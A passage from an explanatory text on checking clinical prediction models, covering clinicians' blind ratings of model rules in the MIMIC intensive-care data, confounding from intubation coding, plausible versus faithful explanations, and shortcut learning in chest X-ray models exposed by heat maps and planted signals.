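| Very low coma score, fast heart rate | 1 | Higher | The database gave intubated patients the lowest coma score |
| Reduced coma score, no fast heart rate | 3 | Higher | None given |
| Old age, otherwise fairly well | 2 | Higher | Clinicians overestimated the danger of age |
| High blood urea nitrogen or bilirubin | 4 | Lower | Clinicians underestimated the danger |
| High oxygen ratio | 2 | Lower | The ratio had become a sign of intubation |

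Intubated patients have a breathing tube in the windpipe, and staff often cannot assess how they respond. The database recorded the lowest possible coma score for these patients, which normally means that a patient is gravely ill and unresponsive. The clinicians assumed the score had its usual meaning and expected many deaths. The original data did not record who was intubated, so the researchers identified these patients in a later release of the database, MIMIC-III, and the team that maintains it confirmed the coding.

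Of the 1,236 patients with a score below 8 and no breathing tube, 28% died. Of the 6,493 intubated patients, 19% died. If all intubated patients were assigned the lowest score, about 20% of low-scoring patients died overall, because the intubated patients outnumbered the others by five to one. A model given only the score will learn a risk close to 20% and underestimate the risk for a patient who really is in a coma. The same coding may also explain the three rules in the second row of the table, since those groups included patients with the lowest scores.

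The oxygen ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's arterial blood with the oxygen in the air they are breathing, and a high value means the lungs are working well. It was missing for 54% of patients, and each gap had been filled with the average, 332.6. Filling gaps this way is common, but the gaps were not random. About 6% of the patients without a value had a breathing tube, compared with 60% of the other patients.

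One of the two disputed rules covered patients with a ratio above about 337, and the other started at about 342. Both cut-offs are just above 332.6, the value filled in for missing ratios, so the rules covered only patients whose ratio had been measured. Most of these patients were intubated. Among those above the lower cut-off, about 60% were intubated, and 13% of the intubated patients died, compared with 4.6% of the rest. The group's overall death rate was roughly 10%. The clinicians had rated these patients as people with good lungs, which fits the 4.6% death rate among those who weren't intubated.

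The rank difference alone did not explain this. Gennatas and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan, who had worked on the problem earlier, with telling them that filled-in averages can distort a model's estimates near the average. The rules also contained a clue, since the median oxygen ratio was exactly 332.6 in five of the six groups whose risk the clinicians overestimated most. Somebody who knows how the database was put together might notice the repeated number, but a doctor rating a rule every 20 seconds has little reason to.

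The evidence that the clinicians were wrong is stronger for some variables than for others. Other studies had already linked high blood urea nitrogen and high bilirubin to death, so the clinicians probably did underestimate those risks. For age, the researchers conclude that being over 80 does not automatically raise the risk of dying in intensive care if the patient's condition is otherwise good. They report a further check of their finding on intubation, but none for age. Hospitals may instead send very old patients to intensive care only when they have a good chance of surviving. The low death rate would then be confounded by that selection, and the clinicians' instinct would be sound for everyone else.

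The researchers judged that six of the twelve disputed rules were right and the clinicians were wrong, and that three others came from faults in the data. They stated no cause for the remaining three.

### The same top feature for different reasons

Gennatas and colleagues also trained one random forest to predict deaths and another to predict the clinicians' ratings. The oxygen ratio was the most important feature in both.

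A hospital that checked this model by showing doctors a list of important features would have found nothing wrong, because the doctors would have expected the oxygen ratio to rank near the top, and it did. But the model used the ratio largely to identify who had a breathing tube, while the clinicians used it to assess the lungs. Intubation was not one of the features, but in MIMIC-III the researchers could predict who was intubated with 97% accuracy from the features together.

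A list of important features doesn't show this because it leaves out which values raise the risk and by how much. The disagreement appeared only when the clinicians were asked specifically about patients with a high ratio. They expected few of these patients to die, but more did. The asthma pattern would probably have stood out in the same way, since doctors expect asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous.

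For this to work, doctors also have to answer before they see the outcomes in the data. Asking them how likely these patients are to die yields a forecast that can be checked against the records, whereas doctors and the model could agree for different reasons that the oxygen ratio is important. Even so, a confounder that shifts the death rate in the direction doctors expect will produce no rank difference.

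### Removing the disputed rules

The rank differences can also change the model. Gennatas and colleagues trained models on 70% of the MIMIC-II patients, removing the most disputed rules first, and tested them on three sets of data:

- **The other 30% of MIMIC-II.** Removing rules made the predictions worse. RuleFit had chosen the rules because they fitted data like these.
- **The same patients after the database had been rebuilt.** The rebuilding changed many of the recorded values. Removing the most disputed rules improved the predictions.
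- **New patients treated between 2008 and 2012.** Removing the most disputed rules helped here too.

But performance on the later data fell when only the 53 rules with the closest agreement were left, probably because the model had become too simple. Models limited to rules with little disagreement also needed less training data. Their performance levelled off at about 400 patients, compared with about 800 for models with all the rules. Models both trained and tested on MIMIC-III did not show this advantage.

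A hospital that tuned such a model on its own held-out patients would therefore conclude that the clinicians' opinions were worthless. The researchers make this point about a softer version of the method, which keeps every rule but shrinks the weights of disputed ones. A setting called λ controls how strongly the clinicians' views count, and if developers choose it using enough held-out patients from the same source, the best value will be zero. They need one dataset from elsewhere to choose λ, or the number of rules to remove, and another to test the result. All of the data in this study came from one hospital, so the study shows that the edited models' performance held up better as records changed, but not that they would perform better at other hospitals.

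Gennatas and colleagues think the method works because clinicians know about real causes, which stay the same when the data change. That may be part of the reason, but removing every disputed rule also removes the ones about urea and bilirubin, where the clinicians were mistaken. The method still works as long as the disputed rules are less stable on average than the others. Repairing the data would be better where possible. If the developers added intubation as a feature and stopped treating the lowest coma score as real for intubated patients, they could keep the rules about urea and bilirubin.

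In the study of children on ventilators, removing the three most disputed rules produced only a small gain. The AUROC rose from 0.791 to 0.799 in the second unit (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.002 to 0.013) and fell from 0.817 to 0.814 in the first. With eleven rules removed, the second unit's AUROC was 0.796, no longer clearly better than the original. Digitale and colleagues say that differences of this size are unlikely to matter clinically, and note that both units belong to the same medical centre. They found no major fault in the data and take this as a reason to trust the model, though it would be a stronger reason if they had first planted a fault and the review had found it.

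Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, borrowed the idea for a warning system in a Guangzhou intensive-care unit but gave up the blind forecast. Three experts scored each of 389 rules from 1 to 3 for how well it fitted clinical knowledge. A rule was dropped if it got the lowest score and was also among the least accurate third. This is a poor filter for confounded patterns, because a rule like the one about asthma is implausible and accurate, so it would stay in. (The system ended up with 180 rules, and this test alone can't have removed more than about 130, so other rules must have gone for other reasons. Wang and colleagues mention excluding rules in which the same vital sign was both rising and falling.)

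Fifteen experts then looked at the training cases that had triggered each of the 180 rules, and edited the rules by majority vote. The F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of events caught, rose from 0.52 to 0.56 on the hospital's test data. The researchers also re-tuned the rules' thresholds after the edits, so how much the experts contributed is unclear.

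### Asking why one patient got the treatment and another did not

Gennatas and colleagues had to work out themselves that intubation was the missing factor. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) propose finding such factors by asking the doctors who made the treatment decisions. A hidden factor can confound a treatment's effect only if it influenced who received the treatment, so the doctor must have had some access to it when deciding. Few doctors could list such factors on request, but they may be able to explain why they treated one patient and not another.

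The choice of pairs affects how much a doctor's explanation reveals. Suppose two patients have the same SOFA score for organ failure, 5, and the doctor put only the first on a ventilator. The score can't be the reason, so she has to name something else, perhaps that the first patient was visibly struggling to breathe. If the second patient's score was 10, the scores would favor ventilating the second patient, so the reason is even more likely to be something unrecorded. If the patients also differ in sex or age, she may name one of those recorded differences instead, and her answer adds no new information.

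Plečko and colleagues therefore compare several ways of choosing pairs. The two patients can match on every recorded feature, or the treated patient can look no sicker than the untreated one on any of them. Such pairs are hard to find when there are many features. A more practical option is to match patients whose recorded features gave them the same probability of treatment. The researchers prove that treated patients in these pairs will tend to have more of the hidden factors, assuming, among other things, that these factors make treatment more likely and that hidden signs of illness tend to occur together. In a partly simulated test, matched pairs pointed to hidden factors more often than random pairs did, although the researchers assumed that whoever compared the patients would spot every difference.

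The test on real data used a language model, BERT, in place of doctors. The researchers trained it to predict from measurements and clinical notes which MIMIC-III patients would go on a ventilator, and selected 2,000 pairs of patients with matching probabilities of treatment. When a condition appeared only in the ventilated patient's notes, a program deleted every mention of it and ran the model again. If the predicted probability of ventilation fell by more than one percentage point, the condition became a candidate confounder. This procedure identifies what in the notes affected the model's prediction, which may differ from what the doctor had in mind.

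The researchers themselves judged 17 of the 20 most frequent candidates to be clinically highly plausible, including pneumonia, fluid around the lungs, fever, bleeding and heart disease. The other three were pain, nausea and swelling.

Plečko and colleagues then checked whether adjusting for the candidate factors corrected a known problem. In three intensive-care databases, standard methods suggest that ventilation raises the death rate of patients who receive it. They consider this almost certainly wrong, since doctors generally ventilate patients who need it. If the candidates were the missing factors, adjusting for them should have moved the estimated effect towards zero. In MIMIC-III, adjusting for lung conditions and signs of infection lowered the estimate slightly, and adding bleeding and heart disease raised it again. None of the changes was statistically significant.

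They suspect that the problem lies in the notes, because even an important condition such as fluid around the lungs appears in only a minority of patients' notes. The factors could be the right ones but recorded too patchily to use. Either way, a list that was 85% plausible left the estimate about as biased as before. The intubation finding is stronger because the researchers could look up who had a breathing tube and see that the death rates differed, so they did not have to rely on plausibility.

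### What the review costs

Clinicians spent about ten hours in total rating the Boston rules, and each received $100. That is little work compared with reviewing an additive model with thousands of terms. Gennatas and colleagues think results might improve if clinicians rated all 2,000 original rules, but at the same speed that would take each of them almost 11 hours.

Averaging also hides disagreement. If seven clinicians answer 5, seven answer 1 and one answers 3, the average is 3, the same as if all fifteen had said that the group's risk was normal. The ranks are also coarse, because fifteen answers between 1 and 5 can produce only 61 different averages. The 126 rules must therefore include many ties, and a difference of a few places means very little.

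Both studies that used blind ratings allow for disagreement among clinicians by dividing the rank difference by the standard deviation of their answers. For the children who had been on a ventilator for 12 hours, −42 divided by 0.65 gives about −65, the most extreme value in that study. A given rank difference therefore counts for more when the clinicians agreed. This is sensible if they are right, but if they all misread "12 hours" in the same way, the formula gives extra weight to their shared mistake. The results also depend somewhat on which clinicians are asked. When Digitale and colleagues used only the senior doctors' answers, three of the eleven most disputed rules changed.

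The investigation afterwards may take the most work. MIMIC is one of the most heavily studied medical databases, with about 1,600 new papers a year by the researchers' count in 2018, yet the coma-score problem had been largely ignored in the literature. Tracing it took a disputed rule, an exchange with the people who run the database, and a later release that showed who was intubated. A hospital reviewing its own model would need somebody who knows how staff enter the data, and access to records that the model does not use. In the invented hospital, blind ratings would probably expose the diabetes branch, but nothing in the records would point to the nurse, so someone would have to ask on the ward.

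## Patterns that look sensible and are still wrong

In blind ratings, and largely in other forms of expert review, doctors pick out the patterns they did not expect. A doctor reading a curve objects when it differs from what she has learned and seen. She can't tell from this whether the pattern is confounded, because a missing factor can shift a risk either toward or away from what doctors expect.

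| | Doctors expect it | It surprises doctors |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | Low oxygen saturation raises the risk of getting worse | High bilirubin raises the risk of death in intensive care by more than doctors thought |
| **Confounded** | An order for antibiotics raises the predicted risk of sepsis, because a doctor already suspects an infection | Asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, because hospitals sent these patients to intensive care |

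Experts reviewing the patterns judge oxygen and asthma correctly, but they accept the confounded antibiotic pattern and flag the sound bilirubin pattern as a problem. A model that relies on the antibiotic pattern will tend to give its warning too late, after a doctor has already started treatment.

Whether a pattern is surprising also depends on how much of it the reader sees, as with the oxygen ratio in the Boston data.

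### How much a reader would catch

In a hypothetical model with 50 terms, five are confounded, and two of those five would surprise a doctor. A doctor reading the model flags 80% of the surprising confounded terms, none of the three confounded terms that look as expected, and 10% of the sound terms.

| Terms | Number | Share flagged | Average number of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded and surprising | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
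| Confounded and expected | 3 | 0% | 0 |
| Sound | 45 | 10% | 4.5 |
| All | 50 | | 6.1 |

The reader catches 1.6 of the five confounded terms, or 32%. Only 26% of the 6.1 terms she flags are confounded. She passes 43.9 terms, of which 3.4 (7.7%) are confounded, compared with 10% of terms before the review, so her approval of a term is only weak evidence that it is sound.

More skill or more readers would not help much. A reader who flagged every surprising confounded term would still catch only two of the five. If a second reader worked independently at the same rates, and the hospital counted a flag from either reader, the share of confounded terms caught would rise to 38%. But the two would also flag 8.6 sound terms on average, so only 18% of their flags would be correct.

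Nobody seems to have measured all these rates for a real model. In the Boston study, three to six of the twelve most disputed rules came from faults in the data, so a quarter to half of those flags were right. The researchers did not investigate the rules where the clinicians and the records agreed, so the share of faults the clinicians caught is unknown.

### The priest's visit

A good reader may catch some confounded patterns even when they don't surprise her. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes another team's model that predicted death in hospital for intensive-care patients. The model used many variables from MIMIC-III, which nobody had selected beforehand. When researchers examined how it worked, they found that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death.

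Few people who work on a ward would find it odd that a model links a priest's visit to a higher risk of death. Families and staff often call a priest when they believe a patient is dying, so a recorded visit reflects their judgment. The association is real, but it could disappear if visiting habits changed. Abgrall and colleagues warn that medical teams relying on the model might then act too slowly or unnecessarily. The pattern would also fail at a hospital whose chaplains visit everyone on admission. Even at the original hospital, the model might rate a dying patient with no religion as lower risk than an equally ill patient who had asked for a priest.

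A doctor asked whether the pattern makes sense can reasonably say yes, but she will probably object if asked what produces it and whether that would stay the same elsewhere. Reviewers could ask the second question about every term, including the ones that look right. If this led the reader in the calculation to flag one of the three confounded terms that look right, she would catch 2.6 of the five confounded terms, or 52%.

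The priest's visit is easy to catch because it is obviously not a symptom. An antibiotic order is harder because it looks like ordinary medical information, and a doctor has to think about why her colleagues place such orders. Shortcuts in images can be harder still, since they may be features that no reader knows to look for.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

A post hoc explanation may show a pattern that isn't in the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, called it dangerous to treat a plausible explanation as a faithful one, and suggested that an explanation that convinces people but misrepresents the model may be the worst case. One of their examples is a program that learns to imitate explanations people wrote. Its explanations may be convincing, but they are not guaranteed to describe how the model reached its decision.

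Suppose the invented hospital's model predicts decline from whether staff ran a lactate test at night. One explanation method correctly lists "night-time lactate test" as the main feature, and another wrongly lists "lactate level". Doctors would probably find the second more sensible, so a developer who chose between the methods by asking them would pick the wrong one and hide the model's fault. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model, so an explanation's agreement with it is not evidence of how the model works.

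Researchers often measure plausibility by recording which features people consider important and calculating the overlap with the features in the explanation, without asking anyone about the explanation itself. If doctors chose breathing rate, oxygen and lactate level, and the explanation listed breathing rate, oxygen and diabetes, the lists would share two of the four distinct features, for a score of 0.5. Here the score is lower because the explanation revealed the diabetes pattern.

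*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) argues that researchers should stop using plausibility to choose or tune explanation methods. It cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common of the twelve criteria.

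Jin and colleagues accept that plausible explanations can help people understand a decision and trust it. They mainly object that some wrong decisions will also come with plausible explanations, and that tuning for plausibility produces more of these. Suppose a model is right for 90 of 100 patients. If all 100 explanations look sensible, a doctor who goes by them accepts every output, including the ten mistakes. If the explanation instead looks odd for six of the ten mistakes and for nine correct outputs, she looks more closely at 15 patients and can correct up to six mistakes. They therefore propose tuning explanations to be more plausible when the decision is better and less plausible when it is worse.

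Their argument is about how to judge explanation methods, but experts reviewing a model are judging the model itself. If someone has already shown that an explanation is faithful, an implausible pattern in it is a reason to investigate the model. But *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that plausibility depends on the user's knowledge and biases, so what looks implausible varies between readers.

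Researchers still count agreement with experts as a merit. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, includes plausibility among the properties an explanation should have. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, September 2026) proposes a way to rank models trained on large and varied data and then applied to new tables, such as a hospital's records. Interpretability is one of the six qualities scored, and is a weighted sum of four parts. The first covers how well a model identifies the features behind a prediction, and whether clinical experts would expect those features. For example, a model that relies on haemoglobin and ferritin (a protein that stores iron) to predict iron deficiency counts as more interpretable than one that relies on a feature with no clear clinical rationale.

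Another of the four parts is faithfulness, which is how accurately explanations of single predictions represent the model's behaviour. Because the framework adds the parts together, agreement with experts can make up for inaccurate explanations. With equal weights, a model scoring 0.9 for agreement and 0.5 for faithfulness gets the same total as one scoring 0.5 and 0.9, if their other two scores are the same. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues inferred the scores in their two case studies from each model's documented design and left measuring them for later work.

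### Equally accurate models with different curves

An additive model's curves are faithful by construction, but the same records can produce several additive models with different curves and about equal accuracy. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared nine ways of training additive models on ten datasets. The average AUROCs of the four best-known accurate methods differed by about 0.002. On the pneumonia records that Caruana and colleagues used, three of these methods scored 0.852 or 0.853.

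Different methods could produce very different curves, as they did for systolic blood pressure in the Boston intensive-care data. A method that builds its curves from small decision trees showed the risk of death dipping near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think this is probably because doctors use these round numbers as treatment thresholds, so patients just above one receive more aggressive care and die less often. A method that fits smooth curves, called splines, showed no dips. Its AUROC was 0.828, compared with 0.834 for the trees.

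A doctor reading the smooth curve would have little reason to suspect that treatment had affected it, whereas the jagged curve might lead her to ask why risk falls at 175. The patients and their treatment are the same in both cases, so whether she notices the confounding depends partly on which method the developers chose.

The jagged curve can also mislead. When Chang and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones generated from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based methods still produced a drop at 175 and abrupt jumps at 225, so the dips in the real data may be partly an artefact. The researchers nevertheless recommend tree-based methods, because these revealed oddities in the data that smoother methods hid. One of the researchers, Rich Caruana, had helped to develop the main tree-based method. In a test on known curves, it recovered them less accurately on average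 than two other methods, one of which was also tree-based.

Some methods can also hide a pattern. A method that picks the most useful feature at each step may give a weaker feature almost no weight and assign its effect to related ones. On records of American defendants, one such model showed little or no effect of race on reoffending, while a similarly accurate model that used all the features more evenly showed a much larger effect. A reviewer who looked only at the first model's race curve could wrongly conclude that race played no part in its predictions.

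Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain why the data often cannot settle which curves are right. The records can only show whether the total score fits the outcomes, not how to divide it among the features. Suppose two kidney tests always rise and fall together, so that each patient has the same standardised value, x, on both. These two models give every patient the same prediction:

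- Model A: 0.3x for the first test + 0.3x for the second = 0.6x
- Model B: 0.9x for the first test − 0.3x for the second = 0.6x

A doctor would probably accept model A. She would object to model B because a bad result on the second test lowers its predicted risk, even though the two models' predictions match for every patient.

Real tests never match perfectly, so the data may slightly favour one version, but the difference can be too small to detect. In an artificial example, Zhang and colleagues replaced one of the features that drove the outcome with a closely related one. The typical prediction error rose from 0.528 to 0.539, but repeated runs of the same model also varied by about 0.01.

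They call for restraint in describing additive models as interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use, and suggest showing experts several good models instead of one. Comparing models would help a doctor see that the negative score in model B was arbitrary, but it also means more reading, since five versions of a 50-term model have 250 terms. And a pattern that appears in every version can still be confounded, as the asthma effect was.

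### What makes clinicians confident

Clinicians may be less likely to question a pattern they expect. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, which tested CORONET, found that health professionals generally liked explanations as a safety mechanism. But for a significant set of participants, the explanations had negative effects linked to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, and worsened over-reliance on the model. The explanations also gave only limited help in understanding the model's limitations.

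The same study also found that explanations reduced automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's answer because a computer gave it. They helped clinicians who were unsure of their decision, and helped less experienced staff learn. Explanations can therefore be useful even if they are poor at exposing a model's faults.

Disagreement can prompt clinicians to look again. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, clinicians who had just concluded that an infant showed no signs of cerebral palsy immediately went back to the video when the system gave a risk of 8%. But if the clinicians and the system make the same mistake, comparing their opinions won't reveal it.

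Clinicians' confidence in a model is a poor guide to whether its patterns are sound. In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) showed 14 doctors different combinations of information about a neural network that predicted death within a year for patients with heart failure. The doctors rated their confidence in the network, and an algorithm used the ratings to learn which combinations raised confidence most. Thirty machine-learning experts tried to predict the doctors' ratings.

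Doctors' confidence appeared to rise most when they could change a patient's features and see how the predicted risk moved. Telling them whether the patient had survived, in addition, added little, although the machine-learning experts had expected the opposite. Doctors rated linear approximations of the network as the least useful kind of general information. The combination with the most general information produced less confidence than some shorter combinations. Lahav and colleagues say they need more participants to get statistically significant results.

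The doctors' response to the outcomes was defensible. Each saw only four patients, and a patient with a 15% risk can die without the model being wrong. But if doctors gain confidence from seeing the predicted risk change as they expect, a confounded pattern that agrees with medical opinion could raise their confidence as much as a sound one. The algorithm would learn to show either kind of pattern, because it was trained only to increase confidence.

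Orlowska's thesis studies explanations for a model that sorted covid-19 patients for discharge or admission. It reports that clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, though only half of the predictions they saw were correct. In every 100 predictions, then, they followed at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. This figure alone doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, since clinicians might have followed the model as often without them.

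### When a partial check is worth having

A check that catches 32% of confounded terms still leaves a hospital with fewer of them. The terms it catches may also be the more dangerous ones, because following a model that agrees with medical opinion may change little, while following one that contradicts it means treating patients differently, for example by sending people with asthma and pneumonia home.

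This argument is reasonable but has exceptions. If the invented hospital's nurse had visited patients under 50 and kept them safe, the model would predict low risk for them. No doctor would question that prediction, because doctors expect younger patients to be at low risk, and a manager could use it to cancel the visits. Expected patterns are therefore most dangerous when a hospital uses low predicted risk to withdraw care.

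The value of the review also depends on what the hospital does with the flags. If it spends a day investigating each one, it takes about six days to find 1.6 confounded terms, which seems reasonable for a model that will affect thousands of patients. If it deletes every flagged term without investigating, it also loses 4.5 sound terms. Deletion can still help, as it did on later data in the Boston study.

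But rejecting everything without a medical rationale would exclude some useful tools. Abgrall and colleagues give the example of the Hypotension Prediction Index, which forecasts low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. They say it works efficiently although its output has no straightforward physiological explanation.

The review does harm if it replaces a better check. Suppose a hospital would otherwise have run a supervised trial that found two of the five confounded terms. If it skips the trial because of the doctors' approval, it finds only 1.6 on average. Doctors on the wards are also unlikely to notice the terms that passed, because they share most of the reviewers' expectations. To find those terms, the hospital needs evidence that does not depend on medical opinion, such as records of which patients received extra treatment.

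## Heat maps and shortcuts in medical images

A committee can go through an additive model one curve at a time, but an X-ray model has no such curves to inspect. A typical network for chest X-rays takes in 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 values, and has about seven million adjustable numbers, so nobody could do the calculation by hand. Developers usually offer a heat map instead, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the output.

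### How a heat map works

The simplest heat map measures how sensitive the model's score for a diagnosis is to each pixel:

importance of pixel i = |∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ|

Here x is the image, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and F(x) is the score. The derivative is the rate at which the score changes as pixel i gets slightly brighter. A program calculates it for every pixel and gives the largest values the strongest colours.

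Suppose a model uses only two pixels, one in the lung (a) and one in the corner of the image (b), and its score is 2a − 3b. The heat map assigns 2 to the lung pixel and 3 to the corner pixel. It shows that the corner matters more, but not that brightening it lowers the score, because the formula takes the absolute value of each derivative. In a real network, the derivatives also change from image to image, so the map describes only the effect of tiny changes to this one X-ray.

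Some methods keep the derivative's sign. Expected Gradients, for example, multiplies each derivative by the difference between this image and a comparison image, then averages the results over many comparison images and over blends of each with this image. If the corner pixel has a derivative of −3 and a brightness of 0.9 in this X-ray and 0.2 on average in the comparison images, its contribution is −3 × 0.7 = −2.1.

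Even with signs, a heat map doesn't make the model simulatable. It shows which parts of the image the model is sensitive to, but not which features of those parts matter. A warm patch over the lower left lung could come from the shadow of pneumonia, the edge of a rib, a tube or the grain of the image. A doctor who doesn't know which of these it is can't predict the output for the next patient, or say whether the output would change if the shadow were half the size. Heat maps are also often local explanations, each covering one image, as DeGrave points out in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024).

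### Pneumonia models and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana for an external test. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

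| Model | Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on both hospitals | Both hospitals together | 0.931 |
| Same network | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Same network | NIH only | 0.733 |
| Same network | Indiana | 0.815 |
| Each hospital's pneumonia rate, ignoring the image | Both hospitals together | 0.861 |

The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 reflects an inflated combined score rather than a loss of skill at a new site, since the network did no better than 0.815 within either of its own hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80% of those without. AUROC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three-quarters of these pairs, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from NIH. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital.

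A network trained to identify the hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. To find out whether pneumonia networks also used the hospital, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score on new images from those two hospitals rose to 0.899, and the Indiana score was 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the rise to 0.899 is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

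Heat maps played a small part in this discovery. The researchers made them for the network that recognised hospitals, not for the ones that detected pneumonia. The maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. Other parts of the image also contained clues to the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A pneumonia network could use these clues from squares over the lungs, and its heat map would then look sensible.

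The scanner was another possible shortcut. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours and distinctive text. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

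*Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) says that the pneumonia model learned to associate portable X-ray machines with pneumonia. The original paper on the model makes a weaker claim. It shows that a network can recognise the department a scan came from, and suggests that a pneumonia network could learn to treat portable scans as higher risk.

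### Covid-19 models and the letters on the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected covid-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. Many of the teams had trained their networks on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources perfectly predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model using 408 positive X-rays, taken mainly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH.

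The model did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on images from the first model's sources. Simpler networks had the same problem. The original networks still had it when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid-19 on the X-ray, which made it less likely that the drop came from the two datasets defining the disease differently.

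The external test showed that something was wrong, and heat maps suggested what. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows that someone had drawn on the published images, the edges of the picture and the area around the shoulders. The researchers then edited X-rays to check these suspicions:

- They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of covid-19 for the negative image rose about a million-fold, enough to turn a predicted risk of 1 in 10,000 into 99%. For the positive image, the odds fell by a factor of about 280.
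- They moved the shoulders of a patient without covid-19 to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images. The odds rose about 700-fold.

As a control, they made the same kinds of edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. In each test, at most four of these had a larger effect. These tests are much stronger evidence than the heat maps alone, because they show how changing the marker or the position changes the output. But the figures come from individual images, so they don't show the average size of the effect.

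DeGrave and colleagues warn that an external test alone may also fail to expose a model that relies on shortcuts. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If covid-19 is more common among men in both places, a model can gain accuracy in both by identifying men. DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of their model's performance to signs of covid-19.

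Chest drains are a clearer example. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. This shortcut would work at almost any hospital, but the model could miss a collapsed lung in a new emergency patient who has no drain yet. DeGrave lists this case among several that researchers found in different ways.

| Shortcut | Evidence that exposed it |
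|---|---|
| The hospital, in pneumonia models | Tests at several hospitals, and training sets with altered pneumonia rates |
| Markers and shoulder position, in covid-19 models | An external test showed a problem, heat maps suggested the cause, and edited images confirmed it |
| Chest drains, in models for collapsed lung | Separate scores for different groups of patients |
| Purple surgical ink, in a skin-cancer model | Outputs before and after someone drew on the skin |

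### Planted shortcuts

The covid-19 researchers already suspected a shortcut when they made their heat maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would help someone who did not know what to look for. They planted one of three signals in the training images: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays, which the model sorted into five stages of bone development; knee X-rays, which it graded for arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds.

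Each signal appeared in only one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the signal to images that the model had put in other classes. They called the model spurious if it then put more than 85% of these images in the signal's class, and normal if it did so for fewer than 10%, whichever signal was added.

They then compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted signal. Their similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones, and they treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

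| Heat-map method | Tag, spurious model | Tag, normal model | Blur, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the formula above) | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

When the tag was in the image and the model relied on it, the maps highlighted it fairly well. But they also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the maps did well with the blur, but an appendix table that appears to report the same comparison gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92, which makes that result less certain.

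A reader who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one. The researchers compared the spurious and normal models' maps for such X-rays and concluded that the maps could not reliably reveal the problem. The maps did differ on the hand X-rays, where their similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. But a hospital wouldn't have a normal version of its model for comparison, and even if it did, a difference between the maps wouldn't identify a tag that isn't in the X-ray.

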